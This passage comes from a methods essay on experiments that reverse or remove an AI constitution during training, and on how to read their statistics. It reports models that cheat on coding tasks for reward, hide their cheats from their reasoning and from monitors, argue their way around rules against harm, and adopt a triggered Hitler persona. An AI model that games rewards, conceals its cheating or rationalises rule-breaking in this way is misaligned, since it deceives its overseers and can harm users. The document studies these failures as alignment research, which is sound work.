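Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, reversed the reward as well as the text. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct by reinforcement learning, having each copy reason in writing before it answered. They rewarded one copy for choosing a safe option over a gamble, another for choosing the gamble, a third for taking a benefit now, a fourth for waiting for a larger one, and a fifth for answering harmful requests. They then prompted each model with a constitution that called for the opposite of what the model had learned.

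All five models eventually disregarded the constitution. After one round of training, the model rewarded for safe choices still gambled almost 60% of the time when its constitution called for gambling. The rate fell after the second round but was still well above 40%, and with more training the model increasingly ignored the constitution.

The models' reasoning changed too. They showed what Howe and Carroll call motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for a conclusion it already favors, and they rarely rejected the constitution openly. In one question, the models chose between a path that might lead to hidden treasure or to nothing and a path that was certain to lead to some useful tools. The safe model, whose constitution asked for the highest possible payoff, chose the certain path and described certainty as the highest reward. The model trained to gamble, whose constitution asked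 for minimal risk, took the uncertain path, arguing that the risk was manageable.

Motivated reasoning appeared in both directions, so it can't be specific to harmful requests or to a preference for risk. Running only the harmful version could not have ruled that out.

The amount of motivated reasoning is harder to measure. The prompt asked the models for their own view before they went through the constitution, which Howe and Carroll found increased motivated reasoning. The judge that rated the reasoning was also too suspicious. After the first round, it rated only 45% of the safe model's reasoning as mostly genuine or better, although the model followed its constitution almost 60% of the time. With an earlier version of its instructions, the judge missed 20% of the motivated reasoning.

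The experiment shows that a reward can override a constitution in the prompt, at least in a small model. To measure how much influence the constitution kept, an experimenter would also need to know what the same trained models chose without one.

A prompt can also oppose the reward during training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models were trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it in all four models but didn't prevent it. In their written reasoning, the models often concealed their cheats or presented them as measures against cheating.

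### Rewards that conflict with a trained character

A constitution might hold up better if the model has been trained on it. In September 2026, Colognese and Ward tested this with the most complete set of experimental arms, training models to have characters that favored cheating, opposed it or were neutral about it. They then rewarded the models for cheating. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the models with the anti-cheating character that learned to cheat anyway showed more motivated reasoning and left more of their cheats unmentioned in their reasoning. Colognese and Ward also state in their post's title that character training can reduce cheating.

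Khursheed and colleagues used a broader constitution and a longer pipeline, but did not test a reversed version. They wrote three constitutions: one justified the five rules by the constitution's authority, one justified them by loyalty to America, and one gave no reasons. Character training on each constitution used 25 million tokens of documents, about 5,100 answers and 60 steps of reinforcement learning.

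The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm, but only when requests were disguised in a particular way. They rewarded refusal when harmful requests were stated plainly. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new disguised requests.

| Model and reward | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, rewarded for breaking the rule | 8% | 82% | 92% |
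| Character-trained, same reward | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, constitution still rewarded on other requests | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

With the same reward, character training gave a clear advantage at 60 steps and very little at 120. Part of this decline could be a ceiling effect, because both rates were approaching 100%. But the protection did weaken, because the gap also shrank in log-odds, from 1.1 to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7.

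It lasted longer when a judge kept rewarding responses that followed the constitution on the other requests. This reward wasn't enough by itself, since the starting model still reached 67% after 60 steps. Character training and continued reward together had a much larger effect than either alone, although each range in the last row of the table comes from only six training runs.

Reminding the models of their constitution helped a little, but most of the damage remained. In one test, the researchers began each model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution, and compared this with a sentence about restating the problem. The outcomes differed for 677 of 3,458 requests, and in 524 of those the model refused only with the reminder. The net gain in refusals was about 11 percentage points.

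### Removing the rule against harm

If the rule against harm had slowed the erosion, the erosion should have been faster in a model trained without it. Khursheed and colleagues took the version of the constitution that gave no reasons and deleted only the section on harm. They also removed the harm criteria from the judges that filtered the answers and supplied the reward, so that the model couldn't learn the rule from them.

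After 60 steps of the opposing reward, this model gave harmful answers to 58.7% of the disguised requests. The average rates for the three constitutions that included the rule ranged from 55.0% to 64.3%, and the starting model's rate was 81.9%. Training without the rule therefore reduced harmful answers by about 23 percentage points, and adding the rule made no clear difference.

The same was true before the opposing reward was applied. The model without the rule gave harmful answers to at most 0.7% of the disguised requests, compared with 8.1% for the starting model.

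The control doesn't show what did protect the models. The honesty rule might have made them more careful in general, or reasoning about any constitution before answering might have had that effect. The character-trained models may also have just taken longer to produce answers that could earn the reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally, and these models gave almost no harmful answers at first, whereas the starting model gave some. Training a model on a constitution with only the cheese rule would help separate these explanations. If that model resisted equally well, neither honesty nor any other moral rule would be needed to explain the result.

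Because this was a removal and not a reversal, a constitution that asked for the opposite might still have weakened the model's resistance.

The constitutions did affect how the models reasoned. By step 120, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a crime was non-violent. The starting model argued this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification at all. The pipeline had trained the models to consult their constitution before answering, and they seem to have kept doing so after they stopped obeying it.

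### Different reasons for the same rules

The reasons for the rules made little difference overall. The three models gave harmful answers at similar rates and argued around the harm rule about equally often. The one exception came when the judge rewarded following the constitution only on plainly stated requests. The model whose rules were justified by the constitution's authority then had a harmful-answer rate of 25% to 31% on disguised requests, while both of the others were above 44%. This advantage didn't appear consistently in other settings.

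In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The starting model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The model with the authority-based constitution reached 52%, and the one with American reasons reached 13%. The researchers found that this 39-point gap was within the variation between repeated runs, and they had only two usable runs for one model and three for the other. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a real effect of the reasons. It is better evidence that neither constitution prevents cheating than that the reasons don't matter.

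On written tasks unlike the coding ones, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the starting model did after the same training, so their character had weakened mainly where the reward opposed it.

On one of the coding benchmarks, AI monitors that checked the transcripts caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats. Most of the difference came from which tasks each model cheated on, rather than from better hiding. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught the cheats about equally often.

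The two harmless preferences also test whether the models had learned the reasons. In the constitution with American reasons, the cheese preference is a consequence of loyalty to America, so a model that had learned this connection should lose both preferences together. But later training often weakened the preference for American companies while the cheese preference mostly survived, even when that training didn't reward breaking any rule. In one such control, run on the models with the two kinds of reason, the models still chose the listed cheeses at least 90% of the time, while their preference for American companies ended between 19% and 89%.

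The cheese rule may have survived because it was easier to memorize. The constitution names twelve cheeses, while the company questions required the models to apply a general preference to businesses the constitution doesn't mention. Whatever the reason, the models could keep following a rule after the value meant to justify it had weakened.

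## Reading the results

After training every arm, an experimenter can draw different conclusions from the same table of rates, depending on how they calculate the error and which scale they use.

### A worked example

In this invented experiment, the original constitution tells the model to recommend pencils over pens and to point out small slips in a user's message, such as a misspelled name. The reversed constitution tells it to recommend pens over pencils and not to mention small slips. The neutral one covers neither subject. The experimenter trains each arm four times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data, and asks every trained model 500 questions about each behavior. The starting model gets 10,000 questions, so its rates are close to exact.

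| Behavior and arm | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a pencil: starting model | | | | | 50% |
| Original | 74% | 66% | 71% | 77% | 72% |
| Reversed | 45% | 42% | 52% | 45% | 46% |
| Neutral | 60% | 55% | 62% | 59% | 59% |
| Points out a slip: starting model | | | | | 95% |
| Original | 98% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Reversed | 87% | 83% | 88% | 86% | 86% |
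| Neutral | 95% | 94% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Applying the earlier formulas to each seed separately gives four estimates of each effect. For pencils, the content effect is (74 − 45) / 2 = 14.5 points with seed 1 and 12, 9.5 and 16 points with the other seeds, for an average of 13. The general training effect is 9.5, 4, 11.5 and 11 points, for an average of 9.

A 95% interval for an average of n estimates is

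average ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates and t depends on how many there are. For four estimates, t is 3.18. The content effect has s = 2.86, so it is 13 ± 4.5 points. The general training effect is 9 ± 5.5 points. The neutral arm's average is also 9 points above the starting model, which suggests that the two texts are about equally strong.

A developer usually wants to know how the constitution would affect the next model trained on it, and measuring how much that effect varies requires repeated training. Treating the 2,000 answers in each arm as independent would shrink the first interval to 13 ± 1.5, but that interval would describe how these eight models would do on more questions.

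Results can vary widely between runs of the same training recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points normally expected from its benchmark of 1,000 questions. The error bars in Anthropic's account of model spec midtraining show only one standard error across four seeds, and a 95% interval would be more than three times as long.

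An exact permutation test avoids assumptions about how the runs vary. It assigns the arm labels to the runs in every possible way and counts how often the gap between arms is at least as large as the real one. Eight runs can be split into two labeled groups of four in 70 ways. In the example, the model recommended pencils more often in every original run than in any reversed run, so only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped have a gap that large, and p = 2/70, or 0.029. With three runs per arm, the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so the result couldn't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the arms didn't overlap at all.

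An average across training seeds can also match none of the trained models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, gave the same prompt to models that differed only in their training seed. Some never showed the behavior under test, and others showed it 90% of the time. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly notes that a mean of its misalignment results would combine qualitatively different outcomes. Publishing the rate for every seed lets readers see these differences.

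### The same results in log-odds

The second behavior starts at 95%, so it has little room to rise. Converting each seed's rates to log-odds before applying the formulas changes the conclusions:

| Behavior and scale | Content effect | General training effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils, percentage points | 13 ± 4.5 | 9 ± 5.5 |
| Pencils, log-odds | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.40 ± 0.25 |
| Slips, percentage points | 6 ± 1.1 | −3 ± 2.3 |
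| Slips, log-odds | 1.07 ± 0.25 | −0.05 ± 0.50 |

In percentage points, the constitution seems to affect recommending a pencil about twice as much as pointing out a slip. In log-odds, the effect on pointing out a slip is larger. The original text multiplies the odds of pointing out a slip by about 2.9 and the odds of recommending a pencil by about 1.7.

The general effect of training on slips also depends on the scale. In percentage points, training seems to make the model slightly worse at pointing slips out, and the interval excludes zero. In log-odds, the effect disappears. The neutral arm supports the log-odds result, because it points out 95% of slips, the same as the starting model. The apparent harm in percentage points came from the lack of room for improvement above 95%.

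Log-odds have drawbacks. Near 0% and 100%, a few answers can change them a lot. Going from 98% to 99% takes only five more answers out of 500, but it shifts the log-odds by 0.70, as much as going from 50% to 67%. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so researchers usually add half an answer to both counts, the answers that show the behavior and those that don't. Percentages also describe what users encounter more directly. A developer deciding whether to ship the reversed model cares that it misses 14% of slips instead of 5%. Log-odds are therefore better for comparing the strength of the texts, while percentages are better for judging whether the difference matters.

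### Five patterns

The table below lists the patterns a reversal experiment can produce. An arm "moves" if its rate differs from the starting model's rate by more than variation between seeds can explain.

| Pattern | Explanations still open | Next comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The arms move apart, each as its text prescribes | The model learned the principles, or it only copied the examples made from them | Keep the examples identical and change only the documents |
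| Both arms move the same way | Any such training has this effect; any text on the subject has it; the generator ignored the reversed text | Add a neutral arm, and score the training data without knowing its arm |
| Only one arm moves | One text is weaker; the other arm had no room to move; a general effect canceled one text's effect | Compare both with a neutral arm in log-odds, then use questions with a starting rate near 50% |
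| Neither arm moves | The texts didn't reach the data; training was too weak; the test can't detect the change | Train on an easy rule through the same pipeline |
| The reversed arm moves toward the original principle, further than the neutral arm does | The reversed text stayed in the training prompts; it made the subject more salient; a few seeds were unusual | Test with and without the training prompt, and add an arm with an irrelevant prompt |

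In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, for example, both arms' scores moved in the same direction. OpenAI trained one model on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and skipped this stage for a third. On seven chat tests, both of the first two models scored at least as well as the third. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. But the experiment had no neutral arm, so 340 million tokens of any similar text might have had the same effect.

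On one of those tests, about concern for human well-being, the model trained on badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on well-behaved AIs. On a blackmail test, the model trained on well-behaved AIs did better, as expected. Each model came from a single run, so two exceptions in opposite directions could easily be due to chance.

### When asking for bad behavior reduces it

Researchers have produced the last pattern on purpose, although it looks like a mistake in the data. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for a bad behavior to the training prompts, leave the training answers as they are, and remove the request after training. The model then shows less of the behavior than if it had been trained without the request.

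Two teams published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without any added prompt, the model later answered ordinary questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model never answered in Spanish once the instruction was removed.

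The team then tried three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" substantially lowered misalignment on all three, with three training runs per arm. On insecure code, a similarly worded placebo prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect.

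*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four other settings, mostly with at least five seeds. In one, the researchers trained the base model Qwen-2-7B on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected output. With two of the four prompts that asked for cheating, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write C#, did much worse.

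The wording mattered in ways that would be hard to predict. In a setting about agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Wichers and colleagues explain this in terms of what is left to learn. If a prompt already makes the model cheat, training on cheating answers gives it little reason to change. Their rough mathematical model makes this precise. Let A be the rate of the behavior in the training answers, and P the starting model's rate when the added prompt is present. If training succeeds completely, then

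change in the rate without the prompt = k × (A − P)

where k is the share of the change that carries over once the prompt is gone. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, covering 32 combinations of traits and prompts, k was usually close to 1.

The sign of the change depends on A − P, not on what the prompt requests. In an invented example, 60% of the training answers admit doubt (A), the starting model admits doubt 40% of the time without a prompt, and k is 0.5. A prompt asking for doubt raises the starting model's rate (P) to 90%, so training lowers the unprompted rate by 15 points, to 25%. A prompt asking for certainty lowers P to 20%, so training raises the unprompted rate by 20 points, to 60%. The arm that asked for certainty therefore ends up admitting doubt more often than the arm that asked for doubt.

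The effect of a reversed constitution depends on where the experimenter puts it. Putting it in the generator's prompt changes the answers and therefore A, while putting it in the training prompt changes P, which has the opposite sign. If it is in both, A and P change together and the model may learn very little.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) describes a version of this problem in which the prompt already produces all the behavior shown in the training answers, so the model learns almost nothing from them. Anyone who finds that neither arm's behavior changed, or that the reversed arm's behavior changed in the wrong direction, should check whether the text was still in the prompt during training.

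P correlates with the final result, but imperfectly. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the bad behavior before training and how well it suppressed the behavior afterward. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. It did not hold in the fifth because none of the prompts made the base version of Qwen cheat, although some of them still suppressed cheating after training.

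*Shallow Beliefs* shows that the same idea can have opposite effects in a prompt and in documents. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on other tests, with scores between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. A training prompt that called cheating acceptable prevented the increase. But when the researchers first trained models on documents with a similar message, scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. An exact permutation test comparing the two sets of runs gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with that many runs.

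### What inoculation may hide

A lower rate after inoculation may mean that the model learned to show the behavior only when the training prompt is present, rather than that it didn't learn the behavior. Riché and Warncke repeated seven inoculation setups with irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about honey. These also suppressed some behaviors in most of the setups, occasionally as much as an inoculation prompt did. But in the Spanish and capital letters setup, irrelevant prompts made the behaviors spread more. Riché and Warncke used one seed per result, so the size of the effect in any one setup is uncertain. They still think genuine inoculation explains most of the benefit when the method works well.

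They recommend including an arm with an irrelevant prompt, and using a test prompt that differs equally from every arm's training prompt. Otherwise one arm may look better only because its test is less like its training. Another check is to reword the training prompt thousands of ways, so that the model has no fixed phrase to attach the behavior to. In their experiments, this often restored the wanted behavior but usually restored the unwanted behavior too.

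Dubiński and colleagues found that even a prompt with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt can bring the behavior back. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to adopt Hitler's identity when a question included a certain formatting instruction, and inoculated it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With the formatting instruction but no system prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers to 6% of general questions, compared with 11% without inoculation. Adding the inoculation prompt raised the rate to 13%, and nearly all answers to a question about the model's name then identified it as Hitler. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the Hitler identity at substantial rates.

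Some reversal experiments keep the constitution in the training prompts. If the experimenter then tests both arms with the original constitution in the prompt, it may trigger what the reversed arm learned from the reversed one, because a reversed principle shares most of its words with the original.

Published effects can also look small because the rates are near zero. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut misaligned answers in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger drop than placebo prompts produced. The drop is at most 7 percentage points, but in log-odds it is about as large as a drop from 97% to 50%.

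### Choosing what to measure

A model's stated values are easy to measure but can be badly misleading. After reading the documents in *Shallow Beliefs*, the model described cheating favorably, defended that view in debates and rated its own cheating solutions more highly. An experimenter who relied on interviews would have called the training a success. Baines and colleagues' charter model likewise kept endorsing its charter after it had mostly stopped following it. The main measure should therefore be a choice that has consequences within the test, such as which product the model orders. Stated views should be reported separately.

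The test questions shouldn't repeat the training text. A model that has memorized "recommend a pencil over a pen" can pass a test that asks it to choose between the two. Asking what to pack for an exam, or what to buy for a crossword fan, requires it to apply the preference to a new situation. Questions in other areas are harder still, and using questions at varying distances from the training text shows how far an effect extends. In OpenAI's experiment, the three models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions closely related to the training documents. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook and had no consistent direction on chat and agent tests.

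But testing only on questions unlike the training data can miss changes in behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A reversed arm could likewise look unaffected, so the experimenter should include some questions with cues from the training data and report those results separately.

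As when checking the training data, the judge shouldn't know which arm an answer came from. The experimenter also needs to count the answers that the judge throws out. Tan and colleagues discarded answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for coherence before calculating the share that were misaligned. This filter is reasonable, but if reversed training makes a model ramble, more of its answers will be discarded and its misalignment rate will come from a more selected set. Tan and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 50 for alignment, while *Context Awareness* used 30 or less, so their rates aren't comparable.

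A model that shows less of a bad behavior doesn't necessarily show more of the good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely both corrected a user's false claim and gave the right answer. A test that counted only agreement with the user would have missed this. For a reversed pair, the experimenter should count both behaviors and any answers that show neither.

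Finally, the experimenter should test all the arms again after the same further training. Most of the differences between OpenAI's models faded after training on reasoning tasks, but an effect can also first appear after further training. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a second experiment, in which a model was trained on about 19,000 documents that described cheating AIs as judging actions by their consequences. The documents alone had little effect on the model's own ethical reasoning. After the model learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences much more often, while a model that learned to cheat without the documents did not.

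### What a null result leaves open

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the effect is zero. Suppose a third behavior in the invented experiment has a content effect of 1 ± 4.5 points. The true effect could be as large as 5.5 points, which is nearly half the effect on pencils.

To support a claim of no effect, the experimenter can run an equivalence test. They decide in advance what size of effect is too small to matter, say up to 3 points in either direction, and check whether a 90% interval for the effect lies within that range. Here the interval would run from −2.4 to 4.4, so the test fails. With the same average and spread, eight seeds would be enough to pass.

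Choosing the equivalence margin takes as much thought as choosing the test. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used a 3-point margin to show that inoculation works equally well on models with different pretraining. The strong prompt's whole effect was about 7 points, so a 3-point margin would treat two effects as equal even if one was little more than half the other.

Even a precise null result applies only to the model and amount of training used. A small model, like the smallest one Baines and colleagues tested, may not understand a principle well enough to apply it, or may need many more examples, so extrapolating from its null result to a frontier model would be a guess.

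Weak training has a similar effect. *Shallow Beliefs* used about 200 million tokens of documents and trained a small set of added weights. It notes that this is probably little compared with what developers now use, and that more training might have worked.

A positive control makes a null result more informative. If the same pipeline makes the model prefer pencils but doesn't make it point out fewer slips, a broken pipeline is probably not the reason. The documents about cheating and consequences were the positive control in *Shallow Beliefs*. They showed that documents could steer later learning in the same model. But the control should be about as hard to train as the behavior under test, because success with pencils doesn't show that the training was strong enough to change a firm habit.
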